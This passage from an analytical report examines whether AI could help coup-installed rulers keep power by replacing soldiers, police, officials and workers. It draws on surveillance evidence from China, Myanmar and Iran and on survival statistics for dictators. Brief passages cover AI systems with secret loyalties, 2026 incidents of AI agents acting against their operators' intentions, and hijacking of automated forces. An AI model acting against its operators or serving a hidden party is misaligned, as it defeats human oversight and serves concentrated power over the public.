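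Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be loyal to a single leader by default, since courts, legislatures and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They worry that leaders will push for obedience anyway, that a war could lead to hasty deployment, and that it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A junta faces much less resistance, and officers who have suspended the constitution and rule by decree write the laws that a law-abiding system would follow.

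The safeguards they propose are meant to keep rulers dependent on people. For example, a large group of autonomous weapons might act only if several officials approved, or only through the existing chain of human commanders. More tentatively, they suggest that the human army should deal with any domestic uprising alone. They designed these measures for democracies, and a coup leader would have little reason to adopt them.

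They also describe secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. This might let a ruler keep watch on his allies, but it is just as much a danger to him, because the company or foreign government that supplied his army might still control it.

Exclusive access means that a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. A ruler with such access could out-plan his rivals and uncover their plots first. Only a government with power over a leading AI developer could easily get it, so most of the juntas now in power are unlikely to.

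### What a ruler needs from other people

The table lists five things that rulers now get from other people, and what AI would have to do to replace those people entirely.

| Need | What cooperation provides | What refusal costs | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Defence against rebels, invaders and mutinous units | Defeat, or crowds in the palace | Find and attack opponents, hold ground, and repair and resupply itself |
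| Policing and surveillance | Early warning of plots and protests, and arrests | Opposition grows before the ruler knows of it | Watch the population, judge who is a threat and detain people |
| Administration | Taxes, payrolls, courts and public services | Nobody carries out his decrees | Process cases and payments, and deliver services |
| Economic production | Money to pay everyone else | Strikes, shortages and an empty treasury | Run farms, mines, ports and power stations |
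| Advice | Plans and accurate reports | Mistakes and surprises | Analyse intelligence and compare policies |

Advice would be the easiest to automate because it needs no robots, while fighting and production need machines and a way to maintain them. But an adviser's refusal is the least dangerous to a ruler. In the cases described in earlier sections, the refusals that brought rulers down mostly came from people with weapons.

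### Soldiers

In Apolte's model, security chiefs abandon a ruler together once protest leads each to expect that the others will. If the ruler relied instead on machines under a single command, their actions would not depend on expectations about other units, so the ruler would not face this kind of sudden collapse.

He might not need to automate the whole army either. Forethought's researchers note that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they kept the rest of the army from intervening. A small automated guard might similarly protect a ruler. It would have no officers with ambitions of their own, unlike Compaoré's presidential guard, whose deputy commander took power when Compaoré fell.

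To judge how close this is, it helps to separate weapons that assist soldiers from weapons that replace them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) places military AI on a scale from systems that offer options a person can accept or reject to systems that act without anyone's approval at the time. Only systems that act without approval fully remove a soldier's chance to refuse, but his influence may shrink well before that point. Human oversight can become a formality under time pressure, and an operator with seconds to approve each target is unlikely to refuse many.

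Some weapons can already do part of a soldier's job without human control. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used armed drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a person has chosen the target, so jamming the radio signal no longer stops them. These weapons can strike a vehicle or a trench, but holding a city or controlling a crowd without killing everyone in it is much harder.

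Myanmar has had the world's most intensive drone war after Ukraine's. Resistance groups took up drones first, then the military caught up, with Chinese and Russian help. But the junta still needs soldiers and has had to conscript them. The other juntas in power in 2026 also fight mainly with human troops.

Cost is another obstacle for poor countries. Forethought's researchers cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running one robot around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year at $18 an hour and $8,800 at $1. Even the lower figure is more than ten times Niger's average annual income per person, though one robot could cover several soldiers' shifts.

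### Police and surveillance

The best evidence about AI in use comes from China, where police have bought facial-recognition systems for more than a decade. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched these purchases with reports of unrest in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

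Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues first identified the local weather conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, that best predicted whether unrest would break out in a prefecture on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures where police had already bought more AI than in those where police had bought less.

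An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases by police cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, though cameras without AI did not reduce it. AI bought by other parts of local government made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

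The standard error on the main result implies the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Police also chose where to buy the systems, so some other difference between prefectures may explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues say their results do not show that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can replace enforcers, but it concerns surveillance, and officers still made the arrests. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Beraja argues that autocracies may come to look less violent because the technology discourages unrest before it starts. If he is right, AI would protect rulers partly because they would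 less often have to order soldiers to shoot.

China's later record gives less support to the substitution argument. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has counted more of them even as surveillance has grown. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some participants openly criticised the national leadership. Surveillance did not resolve the unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution that give people reasons to protest.

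Both findings can be true, because protests may have risen less than they would have without AI. The monitor may also have become better at detecting protests. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance probably suppresses some dissent, but stress that China's control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. They think AI does more for governments that never built such a network and can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. They name Myanmar's junta as an interested customer.

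### How AI helps Myanmar's junta keep its soldiers

Myanmar's military runs a national tracking system that links identity records to facial recognition. The system operates on computers at checkpoints, hotels and other public places, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. The military claims that the system identified 1,657 wanted people between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, and that police arrested them.

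People still carry out much of the repression in Myanmar. ACLED, which tracks political violence, reports in *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) that police in the cities check overnight guests in private homes and carry out mass arrests. Pro-military networks also watch social media for critics. The military's own figures show that it detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026.

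The system also helps the junta keep its own troops, because deserters now have to get past checkpoints that can recognise their faces. Authorities use the system to arrest deserters, according to Mon News' *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, which cites an official order to offices in Mandalay Region and southern Shan State.

AI can therefore make a ruler safer from his soldiers without replacing any of them, because a soldier who expects to be caught is less likely to desert. This seems more within reach of today's juntas than an army of machines. It helps less against a coup, since plotters intend to take over the checkpoints. The ruler also still depends on whoever runs the system and commands the troops, as Min Aung Hlaing depends on Ye Win Oo.

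### Officials and workers

Unarmed people can also defeat a coup. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. The army's commanders declined to fight them. But the central bank refused to give Kapp money, senior officials ignored his orders, and a general strike cut off the city's water, electricity and transport. He fled after four days.

Myanmar's junta faced a similar strike after its 2021 coup. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped work, and most private banks closed for weeks. The junta suspended more than 100,000 teachers, by their union's count, and kept power because the army stayed united. The two cases suggest that strikes are most dangerous to rulers who have just seized power and have little money or recognition.

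AI could already do some of the paperwork that officials refused to do in these cases. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments will want it for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs and competition with other states. It also argues that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build power bases of their own or refuse orders on principle. Forethought's researchers say that many governments have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. A ruler with cheap AI officials could use those powers against selected opponents, so he could do more while depending less on other people. But AI would also have to treat patients, teach children and drive trains before a ruler could ignore a strike like Myanmar's.

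Economic production is the hardest of the five needs to automate because it involves so much physical work. Automating it would greatly benefit a ruler, since strikes were the only kind of unrest that raised the risk of a coup in Gläßel and colleagues' data. Forethought's researchers argue that a ruler who could replace strikers with AI workers would have little to fear from strikes.

States that live on oil money give some idea of what might follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to these "rentier states", which depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Gaddafi and Obiang, the two coup leaders who each held power for more than four decades, both had oil. This is weak evidence, since Obiang had ruled for more than ten years before his country's large oil fields came into production. Gaddafi's oil money made him less dependent on taxpayers, but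 he still needed soldiers, and he lost part of his army in 2011.

### How much automation would be enough

Boix and Svolik's model of a ruler and his allies suggests that a ruler could become very secure long before machines did everything. In the earlier example, the ruler holds 20 percent of the country's power and his allies hold 40, and a rebellion succeeds only if half the allies defect.

Suppose AI systems that obey the ruler take over a quarter of what his allies contribute. He now has 30 percent and the allies have 30, so a rebellion needs two thirds of them to defect. If the systems take over half, he has 40 percent and the allies have 20, and a rebellion needs all of them. If the systems take over more than half, a rebellion cannot succeed, because even with every ally his opponents would have less than the 60 percent needed to govern.

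The calculation assumes that the ruler controls the machines completely and that his opponents have none. It also treats all kinds of power as interchangeable, although an automated tax office would not protect him from a tank battalion. Under those assumptions, automating part of the army matters much more than automating most of the civil service.

The change might also happen without a plan. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar stressed gradual change as well as deliberate seizures of power. A ministry might adopt AI to save money, and an army might adopt it to keep up with a neighbour. In Svolik's theory, rulers take power from their allies in small steps. Automation could supply many of these steps, and each would have an innocent explanation.

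### Rule without an end

Even a ruler with no human rivals eventually dies, and his successors may want something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove this limit too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.) They use "lock-in" to mean that some set of goals keeps control for an extremely long time.

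Institutions drift from their founders' wishes because people die, their successors have other values, and written instructions can be reinterpreted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could prevent this. Computers can store a detailed record of the founder's goals in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. AI systems that understood those goals could settle disputes about what they required, and the institution could check each new system against stored copies of the original systems. If the institution also had no military or economic rival, little could remove it, and they conclude that it could plausibly last for millions or even trillions of years.

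They claim only that this is technically feasible, and it would require far more security than regimes have had historically. To have even a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average annual risk of losing power below about one in 1.4 million. Monarchies, the safest type in Geddes and colleagues' data, have an annual risk of about one in fifty.

Today's juntas also don't meet the condition of having no rival, because they have stronger neighbours and rely on foreign suppliers. Forethought's researchers worry more about a coup in a country that leads in AI, which they said in 2025 meant the United States and possibly China later. They argue that the coup's leaders might also gain control over the rest of the world, leaving no foreign government able to remove them.

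## The case that rulers backed by AI would still lose power

The case for replacing people with AI depends on the machines obeying the ruler and nobody else being able to take control of them. Even if both were true, he would still eventually die, and he might misread his situation or face an enemy with machines as good as his own.

### The people who run the machines

A ruler's AI systems need engineers to train, update and repair them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs*. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors and sometimes replaced them. An automated state might need only a few such engineers, so the ruler would depend on fewer people than before, but he would understand less of what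 they did because their work is too technical for him to judge.

The engineers would also control much of what the ruler knew. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for news of them. Gunitsky and Schneier expect future rulers to get such warnings through software, which engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay or distort.

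In Boix and Svolik's example, a ruler's share of the country's power rises from 20 to 40 percent if machines he controls take over half of what his allies contribute. But if the chief engineer controls the machines in practice, the ruler still has 20 percent and the engineer has the extra 20. The engineer could then bring the ruler down without help from the ruler's other allies, because his 20 percent and the 40 percent outside the ruling coalition add up to the 60 percent needed to govern.

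When IT specialists began leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government tried to keep them by deferring their conscription, exempting their firms from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. Gunitsky thinks it did so because a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need. But a government at war has other reasons to keep its programmers, and no ruler has yet lost power to the people who ran his AI.

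Most autocracies would have to rent advanced AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the country's largest AI data centre. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards, such as the Varangians who protected the Byzantine emperors, but a foreign government could not disable those guards remotely, as it could with AI run by its own companies.

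AI systems may not do what the ruler wants. Schneier (2026), writing with Barath Raghavan in *Essays*, describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents completed their tasks in ways that ran counter to their operators' intentions. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that a ruler cannot deter an AI agent as he can an officer, because the agent does not fear punishment. That could also help him, since officers often join plots out of fear or greed.

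Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that one hack or illegal order cannot turn a whole human army, because many officers and soldiers would have to go along with it. If autonomous systems replace them, one hacker, one disloyal insider or one system with the wrong goals might turn enough of the force to decide the outcome.

Torges also gives the best reply, which is that militaries could adopt the safeguards nuclear states use to protect overwhelming force controlled by a few people. They could authenticate orders, so that the force acts only on genuine ones, and limit how much of it any one system can access.

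Suppose each control system has a 5 percent chance a year of turning against the ruler. If one system runs the whole force, his annual risk is 5 percent. If five systems each run a fifth of the force and he falls only when at least three turn in the same year, the risk is about 0.1 percent. The lower figure holds only if the systems fail independently, and five copies of one foreign model probably would not. Five independent systems would need separate teams, which might turn on one another as Sudan's rival forces did.

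Torges expects commanders to accept these safeguards, which protect their own control, more readily than checks on their orders, such as requiring a second person's agreement.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the recent incidents seriously but thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by force.

The argument about engineers depends on AI staying close to today's capabilities. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human staff for the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher told him they would soon run themselves. If the researcher is right, the engineers would lose their leverage over the ruler, who would then have to trust the machines completely, with nobody left who could tell him that something had gone wrong.

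### The people who have not been replaced

Any ruler who wants to replace his subordinates with AI must first get through a period in which machines do some of the work and people do the rest. Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* in the Journal of Democracy (2026) describes the gap between surveillance and enforcement. AI can find opponents, but people still have to act against them, and those people can shirk, disobey or change sides.

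Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke headscarf rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that women kept defying the rules and that millions of people joined the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived because its forces, including foreign militias, fired on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras did not reduce the government's need for people willing to shoot protesters.

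Officials can also use surveillance systems for their own purposes or get rid of them. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly changed the covid health codes of angry bank customers to red, which stopped them from travelling to a protest. An earlier Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

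Replacing workers in one job with AI may do little to protect a ruler if the threat comes from workers in another. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of Russia's RT network, said that some of its news anchors were AI-generated and that the police would never need to arrest them. The best-known protest on Russian television, in March 2022, came from Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who walked onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. Replacing the anchor with AI would not have stopped her, although producing the programme without a studio would have.

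Partial automation might provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Sudduth's model, officers tolerate a purge if waiting leaves them no worse off than acting now. If they have a 20 percent chance of a successful coup today and expect machines to cut it to 5 percent within a few years, waiting is much worse than acting, however generously the ruler treats them in the meantime.

Many rulers would lose power before they could finish replacing people with AI and robots. About 18 percent of coup leaders leave office each year, and at that rate 37 percent would still be in power after five years and 14 percent after ten. Poor countries may have to wait at least that long for affordable robots. Rulers who have already survived several years, such as Mali's Goïta, have better odds, and AI might improve those odds further.

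The best reply is that a ruler can use AI to control the people it has not yet replaced. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use it to root out officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate. Myanmar's junta already uses its tracking system to catch deserters. The remaining people would matter more to the ruler but would have less room to act against him. Officers may also fail to notice the threat of being replaced if the ruler automates in small steps.

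If AI could do every job, this argument would no longer apply. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with it. A ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might not have to do so. But he would still have to stay in power until AI reached that level, and which rulers, if any, manage that may depend on partial automation.

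### What the ruler doesn't know

A ruler can lose power by misjudging his subjects or starting a war he cannot win, as Argentina's junta did in 1982. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would help dictators avoid such mistakes, because it could use all the information they collect in one place. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues the opposite. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and AI trained on false figures will produce false conclusions. All AI systems can reinforce their own errors, but a dictatorship has few critics free to point them out.

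The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. People who have lived with censorship for decades avoid writing what they think, so the posts used to train a model contain few examples of what they might write in a crisis. Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model. Yang concludes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less useful information it has for training AI.

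Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that real dissidents are also hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats, and is right 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they create new enemies, and if they raise the threshold for flagging someone, they miss some of the ten.

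Better AI could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say it cannot. If the system flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, the list would contain about 20 people, half of them genuine threats. Their other reasons are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

Rulers may also become worse judges over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, whose argument does not depend on AI, models a dictator who represses his opponents. Repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he picks subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and they serve him worse. His mistakes then lead to more repression.

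AI might break this cycle. Gunitsky and Schneier note that dictators have preferred loyal mediocrities because the most able generals are the best placed to stage a coup. An AI adviser could be competent without being a rival, and it would have no career to protect by hiding bad news. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts similarly told Truex that machines could free governments from relying on informants who have their own interests.

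Yang also found a possible remedy, since training on uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter considerably improved the censorship model. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Journal of Democracy, 2023) argues that autocracies have an advantage because they can gather valuable data from democracies. But a government in Niger or Guinea would find fewer uncensored posts in its people's languages than China does.

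A reader who commented on Farrell's article raised a different objection, that China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without good data on what people think. The reader attributes the party's survival to its revolutionary origins. Coup-installed regimes lack such origins, so not knowing what people think may be more dangerous for them.

Much of the evidence here comes from systems far weaker than those of 2026, and a stronger system might infer much more from evasive posts. Officials would also falsify fewer figures as machines replaced them. Some danger would remain, because a ruler can ignore a correct warning or have engineers retrain a system whose reports he dislikes.

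### Death and succession

A ruler protected by AI will still die eventually, and others must then decide who inherits his machines. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. About two months later, a rival general marched on Rome and the Senate had Julianus killed.

Dictators have trouble preparing for their own deaths. If a ruler names an heir, the heir stands to gain from his death, and ambitious men have someone to gather around. If he names nobody, his allies have to fight over the succession and may start while he is still alive. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who is 84, has made his eldest son vice-president.

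Machines that obey one man need a rule for what to do when he dies or becomes too ill to give sensible orders, and whoever certifies his condition gains great power. In Tunisia in November 1987, Prime Minister Ben Ali had a group of doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit to govern, and took his place the same night. An automated guard that accepted a medical certificate would have let Ben Ali take over, and one that refused all certificates might have kept obeying a man who could no longer rule.

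Succession would end regimes slowly, however. If every ruler took power at 45, could not be removed, and died at 80, each would rule for 35 years. In monarchies, two in five leader losses end the regime. If successions ended regimes at that rate, regimes would last about 88 years on average. Even if every succession ended the regime, they would last 35 years. Military regimes now last less than eight years, so succession would become the main danger only for a ruler who had overcome nearly all the others.

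Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer the best reply, arguing that AI systems could preserve a founder's goals after his death. If these systems obeyed only the heir he had chosen, other claimants would have no armed force behind them. This requires systems that understand the founder's wishes and that nobody can alter, which is well beyond what today's AI could guarantee. The arrangement also gives the heir a strong motive to have the instructions changed while the founder is alive but in failing health. Even much stronger AI would therefore not solve the problem of succession unless the founder could trust it to follow his instructions after his death.

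### Rivals with comparable AI

A ruler's machines protect him only as long as his opponents lack a way to defeat them. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but adds that it also helps activists organise, resist and expose corruption. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that new technologies do not favour either governments or citizens from the outset. Many people expected social media to bring democracy, but governments learned to use it too.

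Activists cannot use chatbots to stop armed drones, so a ruler's more serious rivals are those with forces of their own, such as a provincial governor, an army faction that has automated its units, or a foreign state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because opponents might take over the AI systems that control them, for example through insiders or cyber-warfare.

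Automation would change how foreign governments can bring a ruler down. Sanctions and aid cuts work mainly through people inside the country, and foreign governments would have fewer of them to persuade if machines did their jobs. But a foreign state with better AI might disable or capture the ruler's forces from a distance, without winning over anyone in his country.

A stronger foreign state might not want to remove a ruler backed by AI. Foreign governments have seldom removed dictators, although many dictators had much stronger neighbours. Great powers have often found it easier to keep a client ruler than to replace him, and a ruler with nuclear weapons would be very dangerous to attack.

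A stronger reply is that the ruler may have no comparable rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. But a general in a poor country who rents his AI from abroad would have no lead over his supplier, who could cut him off or help someone else replace him.

This argument would be just as strong for most coup leaders if AI improved, because better AI would also strengthen their rivals and suppliers. The argument would fail only for a ruler whose own country had a large and lasting lead in AI, and no coup-installed regime in power at the end of 2026 is close to having one.

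## Which causes of loss depend on people, and how much their removal would change

Researchers have recorded how hundreds of dictators lost power. Nobody can yet study a ruler who has replaced his soldiers and allies with machines, but these records allow a rough estimate of how much longer a ruler would last if the people who now threaten him were gone.

### Who has to act

The table lists ten causes from the earlier sections. Most of them end a regime only if particular people act. The last column gives the most that AI could plausibly change if it obeyed the ruler, though the previous section gave reasons to doubt that it would.

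| Cause | Who must act for the regime to end | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-coup | Officers with troops, while the rest of the army joins them or stands aside | Remove it, if machines do most of the fighting |
| Elite split | Enough allies to leave the ruler too weak to govern | Remove it, if he no longer needs what they contribute |
| Withdrawal to the barracks | Officers who would rather stop governing | Remove it, if he can govern without them |
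| Uprising | Large crowds, and usually enforcers who won't stop them | Weaken it through surveillance; remove it only if machines replace the enforcers |
| Insurgency | Rebels who can beat the army, often with foreign help | Weaken it, unless the rebels have similar machines |
| Recession | Officers, crowds or rebels who respond to it | Weaken it, since fewer people need paying |
| Sanctions | Officers or businesses who respond, or rebels who exploit shortages | Weaken it at home, but leave him exposed to foreign suppliers |
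| Invasion | A foreign government and its army | Leave it |
| Assassination | One killer, then successors who cannot hold the regime together | Weaken it |
| Natural death | Heirs and allies who cannot agree on a successor | Leave the death; perhaps weaken the struggle that follows |

Withdrawal to the barracks depends on people more than any other cause in the table. More than half of the military regimes that fell in Geddes and colleagues' data ended without force. AI could in principle remove withdrawal, the most common way juntas end, but only by turning the junta into one-man rule.

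An uprising usually needs a crowd and security forces that let it through. Machines that obeyed every order would never let it through, but AI can reduce the size of the crowd long before such machines exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems in several kinds of political regime, finds that they can strengthen coercion and help governments act against opponents before those opponents organise. The features that make this possible, such as pooling large amounts of data and relying too heavily on automated decisions, do not require highly accurate or advanced AI.

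Assassination and natural death threaten the leader more than the regime. In 2001 a bodyguard shot Laurent Kabila, who had come to power in the Congo through a rebellion, and his son took over within days. An AI guard might have saved Kabila, but his regime survived his death.

Kendall-Taylor found in *When Dictators Die* that a ruler's natural death in office, unlike most leadership changes, rarely creates an opening for regime change. This is probably because a dictator who dies in office has usually kept his followers loyal, and they want to keep what they have. A ruler who had replaced those followers with machines would leave fewer people with a reason to preserve his regime, so his death might be more likely to end it.

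### The arithmetic of removing a cause

Coup leaders average 5.4 years in office, according to Zhu, which implies that about 18.5 percent leave each year. If each cause of loss carries a constant yearly risk and the causes are independent, the risks add up:

h = h(insiders) + h(public) + h(assassins and foreign governments)

Removing a cause takes its term out of the sum, and the average time in office becomes 1 divided by the remaining sum. The shares below come from Svolik's counts of how 303 dictators fell.

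| Who removed the dictator | Number | Share | Yearly risk for a coup leader | Average time in office without this cause or those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% | 12.5% | 17 years |
| Popular uprisings and public pressure | 62 | 20% | 3.8% | 45 years |
| Assassins and foreign governments | 36 | 12% | 2.2% | – |

If insiders never removed them, coup leaders would last about three times as long as they do now. If uprisings and public pressure never removed them either, they would last more than eight times as long as now. Both estimates depend on several doubtful assumptions.

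The shares come from dictators of every kind, so they may not hold for coup leaders. The 68 percent seems sound, since Zhu cites another dataset in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 percent. But Svolik counts any officer who stages a coup as an insider, even one far from the ruler's circle. In Sudduth and Bell's data, a leader's own colleagues removed only 102 of the 270 leaders who fell against their will. A coup leader who escaped only removal by colleagues would average 8.7 years in power. Replacing ministers and advisers with AI while keeping a human army would therefore achieve much less than the table suggests.

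The risk also changes over time. Sudduth and Bell's main model implies that, for leaders who took power by overthrowing a whole regime, the odds of removal by colleagues fall by about two thirds between the first year and the tenth, while the odds of overthrow by rebels, protesters or a regime-change coup roughly quadruple. Being ten years older raises the odds of overthrow by another half. A ruler whose colleagues could not remove him would gain most in his early years and then face a growing risk of overthrow, so the 17-year estimate is probably too high.

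The calculation also leaves out natural death. If every coup leader took power at 45 and died at 80, the average without losses to insiders would be 15 years instead of 17, and the average without losses to insiders, uprisings or public pressure would be 24 years instead of 45.

### Exits that nobody forced

The largest problem is that Svolik counted only unconstitutional exits, while Zhu's average covers every kind of exit. Of Zhu's 141 coup leaders, only 70 lost power by force or under pressure. Applying Svolik's shares to all 141 assumes that insiders and crowds caused the peaceful exits in the same proportions as the unconstitutional ones.

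A coup leader's 18.5 percent yearly risk of leaving office consists of about 9 percentage points from forced exits and 9.5 from all other exits. The next table gives his average time in office under three assumptions about the other exits, with his death still set at 35 years after he takes power.

| What happens to the exits that nobody forced | Without insiders | Also without uprisings and public pressure |
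|---|---|---|
| They have the same causes as forced exits | 15 years | 24 years |
| They continue at the present rate | 8 years | 9 years |
| They stop, so he leaves only by force or death | 22 years | 29 years |

The answer ranges from 8 to 29 years. Most of the spread depends on how many of the leaders who left peacefully would have stayed if they could, which has little to do with coups.

Some leaders recorded as leaving voluntarily would clearly have stayed if other officers had helped them. Sudduth and Bell record Augusto Pinochet's departure in 1990 as a voluntary resignation, but he left peacefully because other officers would not help him stay. In October 1988 he held and lost a plebiscite on another eight years in office. That night the air force chief, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters about the loss before the government admitted it, and the service chiefs refused to give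 Pinochet emergency powers.

A second entry in the same list is probably a mistake. Alfredo Stroessner's exit in Paraguay in 1989 is classified as a voluntary resignation, although the list records that his successor took power in a regime-change coup. By contrast, some officers, such as those who led the 2010 coup in Niger, meant to hand over power from the start, and AI would not change their plans.

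Researchers could settle much of this by recording, for each peaceful exit, whether the leader tried to stay and who stopped him. Only a few dozen of Zhu's coup leaders left peacefully. The first and third rows of the table are the better guides if colleagues or crowds stopped most of these leaders, and the second row is better if most wanted to leave.

### Are insiders the cause or the means?

Most rulers who fall by force fall to insiders, but that does not show why the insiders acted. Officers and ministers may have had reasons of their own, such as ambition or fear of a purge, or they may have acted because of poverty, war or foreign pressure. Protests, for example, led Sudan's generals to arrest Omar al-Bashir in 2019.

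If insiders are the cause, removing them eliminates their 12.5 points of risk and leaves the other dangers unchanged. If they are the means by which other causes, such as recessions, bring down a ruler, the result depends on whether anyone else can take their place. A recession that once prompted a coup might instead lead to an uprising, making uprisings and insurgencies more common, especially in bad years. If no one can replace the insiders, the ruler would be as safe as if they had been the cause, and economic crises would no longer affect his survival.

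Let r be the share of the insider risk that returns by other routes. The average time in office is then

5.4 / (1 − 0.68 × (1 − r))

The average is 17 years if none of the removed risk returns, 11 if a quarter returns, and about 8 if half returns. Most of the gain therefore disappears even if other people pose only half the risk that insiders did. The returning risk could also come from new insiders, such as the engineers who run the machines, or from the machines themselves.

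Nyrup (2020) provides the most direct test in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*. He built a dataset of cabinet members to measure how far a ruler's own elite could constrain him, and he also measured the strength of organised civil society. Only constrained autocrats lost office because of a severe recession. This suggests that when nobody around the ruler can punish him for a crisis, nobody else does so reliably. Nyrup also found that the economy did worse under the same ruler when he was less constrained. A ruler without insiders may therefore face more recessions but be less likely to lose office over each one.

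Sudduth and Bell's results point partly the other way. In their data, slow growth raised the risk that outsiders would overthrow a leader but had no clear effect on removal by his colleagues. When they modelled the two kinds of coup separately, growth had no clear effect on either, so the danger in a recession seems to come mainly from protests and rebellions. That danger would remain if insiders disappeared. Civil war raised the odds of overthrow by outsiders about sixfold, also without clearly affecting removal by colleagues.

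Doubling a country's income was associated with about 30 percent lower odds of a regime-change coup, but its effect on reshuffling coups could not be distinguished from zero. Quarrels among colleagues therefore seem to be a cause in their own right, while regime-change coups seem to be partly a way that poverty ends regimes.

That distinction narrows the range. Colleagues removed 102 of the 270 leaders in Sudduth and Bell's data, and regime-change coups removed 66. Suppose all the risk of removal by colleagues disappeared permanently.

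- If all the risk from regime-change coups returns by other routes, coup leaders would average about 9 years.
- If half of it returns, they would average about 11.
- If none returns, they would average about 14.

These figures still rest on the assumption that unforced exits had the same causes as forced ones. They also rest on the absence of a clear effect, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect of zero. Galetovic and Sanhueza did find that recessions made coup attempts more likely, though many of those attempts failed.

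A better study would track each ruler month by month, recording recessions, military defeats and aid cuts, along with every attempt to remove him and who made it. It would compare the years when his allies could still remove him with the years when they could not. If shocks led to more uprisings and insurgencies in the second period, other people had replaced insiders in trying to remove him. Shocks that begin abroad, such as a fall in the world price of cocoa, would be the most informative, because the ruler's quarrels with his allies cannot have caused them.

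### Rulers who had already subdued their allies

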